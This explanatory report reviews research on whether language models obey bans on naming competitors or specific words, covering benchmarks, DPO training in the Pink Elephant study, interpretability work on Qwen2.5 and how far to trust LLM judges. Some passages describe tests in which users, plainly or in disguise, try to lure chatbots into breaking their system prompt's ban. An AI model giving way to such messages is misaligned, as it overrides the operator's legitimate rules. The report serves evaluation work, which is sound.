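These results concern software that blocks names for the model. A model given only the instruction can fail even when it has the relevant knowledge. GPT-3 wrote that Lord Melbourne served as Home Secretary and Prime Minister, so ignorance of his career can't explain why it named him.

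A company could list all its competitors in the prompt so that the model doesn't have to identify them, but long lists are harder to check. In *Large-Scale Constraint Generation*, Boffa and You (2025) asked Llama and DeepSeek models whether a sentence contained any word from a list of 10 to 1,000 forbidden words. Accuracy fell sharply as the list grew, and improved by 8–13% when a small separate model first narrowed the list to the most likely matches. The study used ordinary words rather than names, and the models checked text rather than writing it. Still, a conventional program can search for 1,000 names without losing accuracy.

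### Later tests of class bans

All the models tested on COGNAC date from 2022 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published results for newer ones. The closest recent tests are of chatbots that companies forbid to mention competitors.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between a system prompt and a user. In 15 scenarios, the system prompt forbids naming or recommending competitors' brands, and the user tries to get the model to break the rule. The benchmark groups this rule with three others, which are keeping to a topic, avoiding a topic and not criticising the company. Models obeyed the four rules 93.8% of the time on average. They scored 97.1% on keeping to a topic and 96.4% on not criticising the company, so the other two rules must average about 91%. If no model ever broke the rule about avoiding a topic, compliance with the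 ban on competitors would be about 82%, the lowest value these figures allow.

The best models do better than that. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% on this group of rules in all five runs, so it never broke the ban on competitors. However, a refusal can count as obeying a prohibition.

*Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores. One of its simulated companies is a car maker whose chatbot must not mention any other manufacturer. GPT-5 correctly handled only 28.6% of plainly forbidden requests to this chatbot and 9.2% of disguised ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% and 30.5%. These figures cover all the company's prohibitions, not just the one on competitors. An LLM judge accepted an answer only if the chatbot explicitly refused. If a customer asked how the company's car compared with a Toyota, and the chatbot described the company's car without naming any other, the answer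 would count as a failure.

A car maker could use COGNAC's method to measure how often its chatbot avoids naming competitors while still helping the customer. It would search each answer for competitors' names and aliases, and then for the product the customer asked about.

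## Training a chatbot to avoid one entity: the Pink Elephant study

A company whose chatbot keeps naming a competitor can reword the instruction, block the name with software, or train the model to obey such bans more reliably. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) tried training in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*. They called the banned entity the Pink Elephant, because people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. The Grey Elephant is the entity the chatbot should discuss instead. One of their pairs is Nike and Adidas, so a shoe shop might tell its chatbot to discuss Nike and not mention Adidas.

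The researchers wanted a single model that would obey a ban on any entity a developer might later choose, because training a separate model for each banned name would cost too much. The study, published in February 2024, tested GPT-4 and several models derived from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so its results tell us little about current chatbots. But unlike IFEval and COGNAC, it measured base rates, and its methods for making training data and checking replies would work with any model.

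### Building the conversations

GPT-4 suggested 200 everyday topics, and the researchers removed unsuitable ones, such as the legal system of extraterrestrial life. GPT-4 then listed about 2,500 pairs of alternatives or competitors within those topics, which the researchers checked by hand. Many of the pairs are not named entities. Six of the ten pairs printed as examples are ordinary terms, such as fixed costs and variable costs, and the other four are proper names, such as Staples and Office Depot.

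StableBeluga2-70B, a model derived from Llama 2, did most of the writing:

1. It listed 50 themes that could lead a conversation from the permitted entity to the banned one.
2. It planned a conversation around a theme. One plan moves from musical tastes to live concerts, then to concerts that mix genres, and ends with the chatbot recommending a live orchestral performance, the banned entity.
3. It wrote the conversation, and the researchers discarded the plan.
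4. It criticised the chatbot's last reply, then rewrote that reply to leave out the banned entity and return to the permitted one.

Without a plan, the conversations were neither fluent nor realistic. But when the model's context still included the plan in step 4, the model tended to leave the banned entity in.

The researchers cut each conversation at the chatbot's first mention of the banned entity. They dropped a conversation if the original last reply did not mention the entity or if the rewritten reply still did. Of the 162,000 conversations left, they used 96% for training, 2% for validation and 2% for the final test, with no pair of entities in more than one part. The test therefore measures whether a model avoids banned entities that it was not trained to avoid.

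### Training on a reply and its rewrite

Preference training needs two replies to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Usually a model writes both replies, and a person or another model chooses between them. This works poorly for bans because both replies may mention the banned entity, or neither may. Even if only one mentions it, the replies may also differ in length, tone and accuracy, and the model can learn from those differences instead.

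Pairing a reply with its rewrite avoids these problems. Suppose the original reply recommends an Adidas shoe for trail running, and the rewrite recommends a Nike shoe in nearly the same words. Nobody has to rank the two, and the main difference between them is the one the model should learn. Castricato and colleagues called this approach Direct Principle Feedback.

They trained on the pairs with a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, known as DPO. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training. For each pair, it computes a penalty, or loss:

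loss = −log σ( β·log[P(good) / P₀(good)] − β·log[P(bad) / P₀(bad)] )

"Good" is the rewritten reply and "bad" is the original. P is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and P₀ is the probability that the frozen copy gives it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy. Castricato and colleagues chose a fairly high value, 0.5, because they wanted the model to obey bans but otherwise change little.

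At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, the number inside σ rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.41. The software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss and makes larger adjustments for pairs the model ranks wrongly.

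The loss can fall even when the rewrite becomes less likely. If the probability of the rewrite halves while that of the original falls to an eighth, the loss is also 0.41. The model has learned to prefer the rewrite to the original, but it is now less likely to write either, so some other reply must have become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that this happens most when the model represents the two replies similarly. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals to unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) proposes countering this by reducing the weight of the worse reply in the formula.

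Pairs made of a reply and a light rewrite of it could easily cause this failure. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on such pairs to improve its general abilities. On one version of a test of hard questions, DPO raised the model's best score by only 0.55 points with the rewritten pairs, compared with 4.00 points with pairs of the model's own replies ranked by GPT-4. On a later version of the test, the two kinds of data did about equally well. The rewritten pairs gave the best results in the study, a gain of 7.65 points on the first version, when the researchers replaced DPO with a formula that explicitly rewards a higher probability for the better reply.

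Castricato and colleagues do not report how the probabilities of the replies changed during training, so the same problem may have occurred. If so, it did no obvious damage. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the smaller model's score rose from 5.19 to 5.28 and the larger model's fell from 6.28 to 6.09. Both models improved slightly on a set of general knowledge and reasoning tests.

### Mentions with and without the ban

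For the final test, each model wrote a new last reply to the held-out conversations, once with a system prompt that did not mention the banned entity and once with one that banned it and named the alternative. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply mentioned the banned entity. OpenHermes is a family of instruction-tuned models built on Llama 2, and "trained" in the table means trained on the rewritten pairs.

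| Model | Mentions without the ban | Mentions with the ban | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% | +3 |
| OpenHermes-7B, trained | 34% | 17% | −17 |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% | 0 |
| OpenHermes-13B, trained | 34% | 15% | −19 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% | −8 |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% | −20 |

The base rates are almost identical, probably because they depend more on the conversations than on the model. Each conversation originally ended with a mention of the banned entity, but models continuing it on their own mentioned the entity only a third of the time.

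Training cut the violation rate of both OpenHermes models by about half and brought the larger one close to GPT-4. It did not change how often they mentioned the entity when there was no ban, so the models had learned to follow the instruction rather than to avoid popular brands or the last topic of a conversation. Even the best model in the table broke the ban in about one reply in eight.

The test conversations came from the same process as the training data, which may make the trained models look better than they would with real customers. Synthetic tests can differ from human ones. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), a study of chatbots that must keep to a topic, compared messages that GPT-4 Turbo and people wrote to lure a chatbot into breaking its instructions. Only 4.4% of the synthetic messages raised a subject that the instructions expressly ruled out, versus 17.5% of the human ones.

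### Did the ban backfire?

Castricato and colleagues write that mentioning a topic in the prompt makes a model more likely to bring it up, even when the prompt forbids it. Their evidence is the rise from 33% to 36% for OpenHermes-7B, which they report with a margin of ±1.3 points. They do not define the margin, but it is about one standard error for a test of some 3,200 conversations. The 3-point rise would then be 2.3 standard errors, which would arise by chance about 2% of the time if every conversation were independent.

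The conversations involve only about 50 pairs of entities (2% of 2,500), so they are not independent, and a few unusual pairs could produce the whole rise. On the validation set, which has different pairs, the same model mentioned the banned entity in 34.4% of replies under the ban. That is closer to the test's base rate of 33%, although the researchers do not give a base rate for the validation set. OpenHermes-13B showed no rise, and the ban clearly reduced mentions by Llama-2-13B-Chat and GPT-4.

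Even if the rise is real, it could have several causes. The system prompt with the ban also told the model to discuss the alternative, and a reply about Nike may lead to a comparison with Adidas. A refusal that names the banned entity counts as a mention, and a model has little reason to write one without a ban. If such refusals made up a tenth of the mentions under the ban, removing them would reduce the 36% to about 32% and eliminate the rise.

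The results are good evidence that the ban did little or nothing to stop the two untrained OpenHermes models from mentioning the entity, but weak evidence that it made them mention it more. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tests more directly whether a ban backfires.

### How far to trust GPT-4's judgements

GPT-4 judged whether a reply contained "any direct or indirect mention" of the banned entity. This criterion covers replies that a string match would miss, such as one that calls Adidas "the German brand with the three stripes". What counts as an indirect mention is less clear for some of the other pairs. For example, an explanation of variable costs almost inevitably implies that other costs are fixed.

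To test GPT-4 as the judge, two of the researchers labelled 200 replies without knowing its labels, each other's labels or which model wrote each reply. OpenHermes-13B, the two trained models and GPT-4 each wrote 50 of the replies. GPT-4's labels matched one researcher's on 98.5% of the replies and the other's on 94.5%. The two researchers' labels matched on 95.5%.

Such percentages can flatter a judge when most replies are clean, just as they flattered the model that labelled instructions for Basmov and colleagues. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

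κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each of the two judges kept the same overall share of "mention" labels but assigned them at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Castricato and colleagues do not report κ or say how many of the 200 replies contained a mention. If the replies were typical of those four models under the ban, about 20% would have contained one (the average of 34%, 17%, 15% and 13%). If GPT-4 and both annotators each labelled 20% of the replies as mentions, Pₑ would be 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. The κ between GPT-4 and the second annotator would then be (0.945 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.83, and the κ between GPT-4 and the first annotator would be 0.95.

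The next table repeats the calculation for smaller shares of mentions.

| Share of replies with a mention | Agreement if the judge always answers "no mention" | κ at 94.5% agreement | κ at 98.5% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.42 | 0.84 |

If the 20% assumption holds, GPT-4 was a good judge in this study. The same raw agreement would be much weaker evidence of a good judge if the chatbot rarely broke its ban. A review of medical uses, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), cites a case in which 80% raw agreement corresponded to a κ of only 0.59.

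κ can also be too harsh. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, one judge had a κ of 0.85 for a common kind of violation but slightly below zero for two rare kinds. Chance agreement is so high for rare violations that a few disagreements can push κ down to zero, even when the judge and the annotators agree on nearly every case.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend scoring a judge by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of real violations it catches and the share of clean replies it correctly passes. They give an example with 83 violations in 1,000 replies. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and judged 85% of all replies correctly. Judge B caught only 57% of the violations but judged 90% of all replies correctly, because it raised fewer false alarms. Despite B's higher overall accuracy, A has the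 higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.

Castricato and colleagues do not say whether GPT-4 or the annotator flagged a mention when the two disagreed. GPT-4 and the second annotator disagreed on 11 replies. Suppose the annotator was always right and GPT-4 flagged 40 replies. If all 11 were mentions that GPT-4 missed, it caught 40 of 51 mentions, or 78%. If all 11 were false alarms, it caught every mention, but only 29 of its 40 flags were correct.

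Collot and colleagues also show that the measured difference between two violation rates equals the true difference times a multiplier. The multiplier is the share of violations the judge catches minus the share of clean replies it wrongly flags. If GPT-4 missed 11 mentions, the multiplier is 0.78, and the 19-point fall for the trained 13B model reflects a true fall of about 24 points. If it wrongly flagged 11 clean replies, the multiplier is about 0.94 and the true fall is about 20 points. Training therefore still has a benefit under either kind of error, provided the judge's error rates are the same with and without the ban.

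### Direct questions and refusals that name the entity

In some of the test conversations, the user asks directly about the banned entity. For example, a customer might ask the shoe shop's chatbot whether Adidas shoes suit wide feet. The untrained OpenHermes models often answered such questions, sometimes then apologising that they were not allowed to discuss the subject. These answers are violations even with an apology, because the system prompt makes no exception for direct questions. An answer such as "they run narrow" is also a violation, because it discusses the banned brand without naming it.

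A refusal is harder to classify. In the researchers' example, a chatbot for British students must not bring up American universities. When asked a question, it apologises that it can't answer questions about American universities and offers to help with British ones. The reply directly mentions the banned subject, so GPT-4 should count it as a violation if it follows its instructions literally, even though the reply looks like good service. The researchers also praise a trained model for redirecting a user gracefully with "I am sorry, but I am not an expert in photography" before turning to still life painting. If photography was the banned entity, as seems likely, that reply fails the check too.

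Whether such a refusal should count as a violation depends on what the ban is for. The system prompt in the study told the chatbot not to bring up the entity. If the customer has already named Adidas, a refusal that repeats the name does not bring it up, so it should not count. The refusal should count if the developer wants the name kept out of the text altogether, for instance because the company publishes its chatbot's answers on its website.

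A refusal that names Adidas breaks both rules if the customer has not mentioned the company. A customer who asks for running shoes and is told "I'm not allowed to discuss Adidas" learns the competitor's name and that the chatbot is banned from discussing it. In a guessing game, a refusal like this would reveal the answer.

Castricato and colleagues do not report how many of the mentions came in refusals or how many followed a direct question, so the violation rates of 13% for GPT-4 and 15% for the trained 13B model may overstate how often the models broke the instruction not to bring up the entity. The ranking could also change if one model named the entity in refusals more often than another. A tester could avoid this uncertainty by asking the judge to sort mentions into answers about the entity, refusals that repeat the name from the user's message, and refusals that introduce it. Developers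 can avoid the problem by giving the chatbot a refusal that doesn't name Adidas, such as "I can only help with Nike shoes."

### Later work on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the study directly on newer models. The closest later training experiment is in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which used DPO to make models follow system prompts in general. The preferred replies came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from a weaker model, Mistral 7B, so the two replies in a pair could differ in many ways. Training greatly improved results on several benchmarks, but bans remained difficult. About half of the 239 test cases the researchers wrote by hand add a list of banned words to a realistic system prompt. Both the original Llama 3.1 8B and their trained version did much worse on these cases than on those without a list.

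Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They gave each model a secret word, such as "violin", told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. No story contained the secret word. This test was easier than the Pink Elephant conversations because a story can be about anything, while those conversations were designed to lead to the banned entity.

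The models were much worse at avoiding hints. One story whose secret word was "violin" describes a slender stringed instrument and a bow. It would pass a string match, but a judge looking for indirect mentions should flag it. When Opus 4.6 read its own stories and had up to 20 guesses at each secret, it named the exact word in 14 of 30 trials.

Holtzman and West also tried an instruction that resembles the Grey Elephant, telling the model to focus on a second word instead of the secret and to mention neither. They then showed a model two stories and asked which had been written with a given secret, so guessing would be right half the time. For Llama 4 Maverick, the second word reduced correct answers from 79% to 51%. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Opus 4.6, it reduced them by 16 to 19 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it did not help. Naming an alternative may therefore account for part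 of the improvement Castricato and colleagues measured, but they did not test the ban without an alternative.

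## When the banned word is the obvious answer

A language model can keep "violin" out of a story much more easily than it can complete "The capital of France is ___" without "Paris". In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Shailesh Rana measured how often a model uses a banned word that is also the natural answer, then examined the model's internals to find out why. Rana published the study in January 2026. A November revision corrected several results and largely dropped the original explanation that naming a word in a ban primes the model to use it.

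### The prompts and the check

Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2024. Each of the 2,500 prompts calls for one word. In some, the word is a fact from Wikidata, such as a capital, currency or chemical symbol. Others are idioms with a gap ("A bird in the hand is worth two in the ___"), common-sense statements ("You use scissors to ___ paper") and creative prompts that GPT-5.2 wrote. The banned words therefore include names, such as "Paris" and "Jupiter", but many are ordinary words, such as "bush" and "cut".

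The ban includes the word itself, as in "Do not use the word 'Paris' in your answer." The model answered each prompt 16 times under the ban, for a total of 40,000 answers. A program then searched each answer for the banned word as a whole word.

The software sampled answers at a temperature of 1, but only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. This setting, called top-p, exaggerates strong preferences. A word with a 95% chance comes up every time, and a word with a 3% chance may never come up. The violation rate can therefore differ from the probability the model gave the word.

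Many of these prompts have no good answer once the obvious word is banned. A model can usefully recommend Orwell's novel without giving its title, but if it must name the capital of France in one word, the only correct answer is the banned "Paris". "Lyon" would pass the check but is wrong, and "the City of Light" is more than one word. Some violations may therefore reflect the model's training to answer correctly as much as a failure to process the ban.

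### Semantic pressure

To measure how natural the banned word is, Rana used its probability without the ban, called semantic pressure and written P₀. The same word can appear in several spellings, so the formula adds them up:

P₀ = Σ P(s | prompt without the ban), summed over every spelling s of the word.

The spellings differ in capitalization and in whether they start with a space, because a model's vocabulary often has separate tokens for "Paris" with and without a leading space. If a spelling takes several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If the model gives "Paris" with a leading space a probability of 0.80, "Paris" without one 0.12 and "PARIS" 0.01, then P₀ is the sum, 0.93.

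P₀ is a base rate. The software feeds each spelling to the model and records the probabilities. This works even for a word that would appear only once in 10,000 answers.

The spellings in the sum must not overlap, though. Any answer that begins with "Paris." also begins with "Paris", so including both would count it twice.

### How violations rise with pressure

Rana fitted a curve to the 40,000 answers that gives the probability p of a violation:

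p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76·P₀)

The function σ is the one in the DPO formula, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

| Semantic pressure P₀ | −2.95 + 2.76·P₀ | Predicted violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.67 | 6% |
| 0.5 | −1.57 | 17% |
| 0.9 | −0.47 | 39% |

The observed violation rates were 5% in the lowest band of pressure and 44% in the highest, where the banned word was almost certain to be the answer without the ban. The ban had a large effect, but a 44% violation rate would be too high for a publisher running a guessing game with a chatbot.

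The curve is weak evidence that bans backfire by introducing words the model would otherwise never use. It predicts a violation rate of about 5% at zero pressure, but a curve of this shape can never reach zero. The 5% rate observed in the lowest pressure band isn't conclusive either, because that band includes words with some chance of appearing without the ban.

The slope of 2.76 has a 95% confidence interval of 2.53 to 3.01. Rana calculated the interval by repeatedly redrawing whole prompts at random, rather than single answers. This is the right choice because 16 answers to the same prompt resemble one another, so they contain much less information than answers to 16 different prompts.

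The average trend is therefore well established, but pressure predicts violations poorly for any single prompt. The curve has a pseudo-R² of 0.165, where 0 means that pressure doesn't help predict violations and 1 means perfect prediction. The model may obey the ban every time on one question with a pressure of 0.95 and break it every time on another with the same pressure. A company could use P₀ to find the questions most likely to lead to violations, but it would still have to test them with the ban in place.

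### How far the ban lowers the probability

Rana compared the word's probability without the ban (P₀) and with it (P₁) to see why prompts of equal pressure turn out differently. The drop is P₀ − P₁, so a negative drop means the ban made the word more likely.

At high pressure, the banned word's probability dropped by an average of 0.90 when the model avoided the word and 0.19 when it failed to. A word that started at 0.95 would fall to 0.05 in a typical success and to 0.76 in a typical failure.

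Rana compared successes and failures within the same band of pressure. A comparison across all prompts would be misleading, because a word with a pressure of 0.1 can't fall by more than 0.1. Within bands, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.63 less in failures than in successes (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.65). At low pressure, the ban raised the word's probability in failures.

This gap explains less than it appears to, because Rana sorted the cases by outcome, and the outcome depends directly on P₁. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.76 will usually write it, and one that gives it 0.05 usually won't, so the drop is bound to be smaller in failures whatever the cause.

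A drop in probability can't exceed 1, so an average drop of 0.90 means that the ban almost eliminated the word in nearly every high-pressure success. In the typical failure, the ban hardly lowered the word's probability at all. It was much less typical for the ban to cut the probability from 0.95 to 0.5, say, and for the model then to sample the word by chance.

### Reading predictions layer by layer

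Rana next looked for the point inside the model where successes and failures separate. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the methods plainly and presents a tool that lets non-experts run this kind of experiment.

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers refines step by step. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, such as the words of the ban, and a feed-forward network then processes the result at each position separately. The running state at a position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this state into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

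The logit lens applies that final step to the state after each layer to show which word the model would output if it stopped there. The result is only approximate. Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first halfway through, and that the model may use information that the lens doesn't show as a top-ranked word.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The logit lens showed successes and failures diverging in layers 22 to 27, the last six.

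A second method, direct logit attribution, divides the final score among the parts of the model. It works because every attention and feed-forward part adds its output to the residual stream. The final state is a sum, and so, approximately, is the logit of "Paris":

logit ≈ starting value + Σ (attention push + feed-forward push), summed over the layers.

A positive push raises the banned word's logit and a negative one lowers it. If the feed-forward part of one layer adds 3 to the logit and attention subtracts 1, the layer adds a net 2, which makes the word about seven times as likely relative to other words. Rana found that in layers 22 to 27, the feed-forward parts pushed towards the banned word more strongly in failures, while attention pushed against it less.

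The feed-forward parts may supply the learned answer while attention brings in the ban. But the method measures only each part's direct effect on the score, not its indirect effect through later layers. It also doesn't explain how the model computes "not".

### Swapping activations between runs

The logit lens and direct logit attribution only observe the model, whereas activation patching copies the state at one layer from one run into another to test whether the output changes. In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model gives "Rome" when completing a sentence about the city where the Colosseum stands. When they copy in the layer 20 state from the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the model answers "Paris" instead. The logit lens had ranked "Paris" only third in the copied state, behind "France", so a state can carry an answer that the lens does not rank first.

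Rana also copied layer states between runs of one prompt with and without the ban. If a layer carries the ban's effect, copying its state from the run without the ban into the run with it should bring "Paris" back, and copying the other way should suppress it. Copying the late layers' states had both effects.

Some of this result is unavoidable, because the state after the last layer completely determines the next token. Copying that state at the position where the model makes its prediction must therefore carry over the whole effect of the ban. The earliest layer at which a copy makes a difference is more informative, because it limits where the model could have turned the instruction into a lower score for the banned word. Patching can't show why the ban works for one prompt and not for another with equal pressure.

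### What version 1 claimed

Version 1 of Rana's paper, from January, gave a simpler explanation. It attributed 441 of 504 failures (87.5%) to priming, in which mentioning "Paris" in the ban made the model more likely to write it. In the other 63, called "override" failures, the ban lowered the word's probability but the late feed-forward parts raised it again.

The evidence for priming was mainly about attention. When a model processes a token, it spreads a limited amount of attention weight over the earlier tokens. Rana compared the weight on the banned word in the instruction with the weight on the negation, such as "do not". For the idiom "By the ___", with "book" banned, the model put a weight of 0.30 on "book" and 0.11 on the negation, then answered "book". In version 1, a failure counted as priming if either the banned word received more weight than the negation or the ban raised the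 word's probability.

The advice to developers followed directly. If naming the word causes most failures, they should leave the name out.

The revision withdrew the claim that priming causes most failures and corrected other results too:

| Result | Version 1 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate at the lowest pressure | 9.1% | 5% |
| Violation rate at the highest pressure | 46.3% | 44% |
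| How well pressure predicts violations | "78% of variance" | Pseudo-R² of 0.165 |
| Effect of the ban in failures | 4.4 times weaker than in successes | Drop smaller by 0.63 at equal pressure |
| Late attention in failures | Pushes against the word more than in successes (layer 27) | Pushes against it less (layers 22 to 27) |
| Copying states between runs | Copies from the run without the ban lower the word's probability before layer 23 and raise it from layer 24 | Late layers carry the ban's effect in both directions |
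| Main reason for failure | Priming | The ban never takes hold in the final layers |

After the correction, attention suppresses the banned word less in failures than in successes, which fits a ban that was weak all along. Version 1 reported the opposite at layer 27 (−0.132 in failures and −0.048 in successes), which fit a ban that was overpowered at the last moment.

A careful reader could have noticed a problem with two figures in version 1. Its example of an override failure is "The official currency of Brazil is ___", with "Real" banned. The ban supposedly lowered the word's probability by 0.92 to 0.82, which would mean it started at 1.74, above the maximum possible probability of 1. Adding the probabilities of overlapping spellings could produce such a number, and version 1 added together forms with and without a full stop.

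The other figure concerns patching. In version 1, copying late states from the run without the ban raised the banned word's probability by at most 0.07. If the copy included the position where the model makes its prediction, copying the state after the last layer should have undone the ban almost completely. At high pressure, where the ban lowers the probability by 0.90 in successes, the copy should then have raised it by far more than 0.07.

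### Looking for the cause in successes

In version 1, Rana looked for signs of priming only in failures. In the revision, Rana also looked in successes. The attention sign was slightly more common when the model obeyed (93%) than when it failed (90%).

The attention sign does little to predict whether the model will fail. For example, if the model breaks the ban on 200 of 1,000 prompts, the sign would appear in 180 of the failures and 744 of the 800 successes. The model would fail on 19% of the 924 prompts with the sign and 26% of the 76 without it. An engineer who followed version 1's suggestion to monitor attention for early warnings would raise an alarm on nearly every prompt.

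A model has to identify the banned word before it can avoid it, so a lot of attention to "Paris" may be a normal part of obeying the ban.

The other sign, a rise in the word's probability, predicted failure better. It occurred in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. With the same 200 failures in 1,000 prompts, the model would fail on 34% of the prompts where the ban raised the probability, twice the 17% rate on the others. But nearly three quarters of failures happened without a rise.

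A rise in the word's probability doesn't prove that mentioning the name caused it. The ban adds a sentence to the prompt, including the words "in your answer", and any added sentence can change the probabilities. Separating these effects would take two more versions of each prompt, one that mentions "Paris" without forbidding it and one that forbids an unrelated word. The measure also misses some priming, because a word that starts at 0.99 has almost no room to rise, even if the mention works against the ban.

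*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same mistake across research on how models work internally. Its title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for making so many comparisons. Many methods for explaining language models likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends running the same analysis on such a network and trusting only the trained model's results that go beyond the random network's.

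Rana's comparison is simpler because it needs only the cases where the model obeyed. The same test applies to any explanation of why a ban failed. If a company finds that its chatbot named a competitor after a long system prompt, it should check how long the prompts were when the chatbot didn't name one.

### One small model and one-word answers

Rana tested only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is far behind the best models of late 2026. The curve's two numbers describe only this model on these prompts. A stronger model could have a much flatter curve, and layers 22 to 27 have no direct counterpart in a model with 80 layers.

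The model also answered without reasoning first, which probably made the task harder. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of 1,012 questions in English and Chinese, tests instructions that go against habits from training. One of its eight kinds of instruction asks for deliberately wrong answers, which is close to what a ban on "Paris" requires. On the English questions of this kind, Qwen3-235B scored 58.42% in its reasoning version and 21.86% in its ordinary one. Scores across models ranged from zero for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 93.91% for OpenAI's o3-mini. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the spread shows that we can infer little about one model from another's result.

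A model can paraphrase to avoid a banned word in a long answer, but not in a one-word answer. However, a long answer also has many more places where the word could appear.

In version 1, the internal measurements covered only the first token of each word. That works for "Paris" if it is one token, but it works poorly for a title such as "1984", because in GPT-4 it has the same first token as the other years of the 1980s.

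### Does it help to leave the name out?

Version 1 suggested three ways to write the instruction without naming the banned word, none of which Rana tested. A developer could ban the whole category ("Do not mention any cities"), say what the model should do instead, or describe the word, as in "Avoid the word that rhymes with 'ferris'".

Banning all cities also rules out answers the developer would accept, and the COGNAC results show that models sometimes fail to connect a name with its category. Describing the city instead of naming it works only if the model can identify it from the description, which means the model still arrives at "Paris".

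The closest test of this advice comes from Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 136 requests about 17 concepts, each in five versions. For example, the request "Describe an arctic environment" was used to test the concept of a white bear. Without a ban, 10.0% of the outputs mentioned the concept. None did when the prompt banned it by name ("Do not mention white bear") or by description ("Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions"). When the prompt banned something unrelated, such as flowers, 12.3% of the outputs mentioned the concept.

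In this test, a ban that described the concept without naming it worked no better than one that named it. Outputs written under either ban were also slightly closer in meaning to the concept than outputs written without a ban, by 0.012 on a measure of similarity. Describing a concept instead of naming it offers no protection if the description evokes the concept as strongly as the name does.

The test was easy, however, because a base rate of 10.0% puts most of these requests at the low end of Rana's scale. The bans also differed in more than whether they used the name, since only the description forbade the model to "allude to" the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that mentioned the concept from their analyses of suppression, and if they did so before counting mentions, the exclusion guaranteed the two zeros.

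*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) gives some evidence from Lita, an AI companion product in use. Its developers banned a list of words to make its language less poetic, but only in the prompt for its replies, not in the prompt for the text it wrote about itself. The listed words were 9 to 15 times rarer per character in the replies. The two kinds of text may differ in style anyway, so the ban may not account for the whole difference, but there is no sign that naming the words backfired.

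Lita still used sensory words that were not on the list about twice as often as the people it talked to, even though the ban covered poetic expression in general. For this companion, naming specific words seems to have been the most effective part of the instruction.

Some indirect evidence supports telling the model what to do instead. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four wordings of one rule for programming agents. One wording was a direct instruction to add a certain comment to every function the agent wrote or changed. Another was a prohibition on writing or changing a function without the comment. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed the direct instruction in 71.6% of sessions and the prohibition in 17.3%. For Claude Opus 5 the figures were 78.0% and 70.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two open-weight models rarely obeyed either wording,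 although one also did significantly worse with the prohibition.

This is weak evidence about banned names. Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence per style, and "never … without" is a double negative that may itself be confusing. The rule also differs from a ban because it requires the agent to write something. No positive instruction means quite the same as "do not write 'Paris'".

### Bans that go against a programmer's habits

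If the obvious answer is the hardest to suppress, bans should also fail when they forbid a model's usual way of doing a job. Tang (2026) found this pattern in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*. The main experiment gave models 12 programming tasks with six instructions each. Before seeing the results, Tang marked two of the six as contrary to a model's default behavior. In 247 completed runs, models followed these two instructions 90.5% of the time and the ordinary ones 99.8% of the time.

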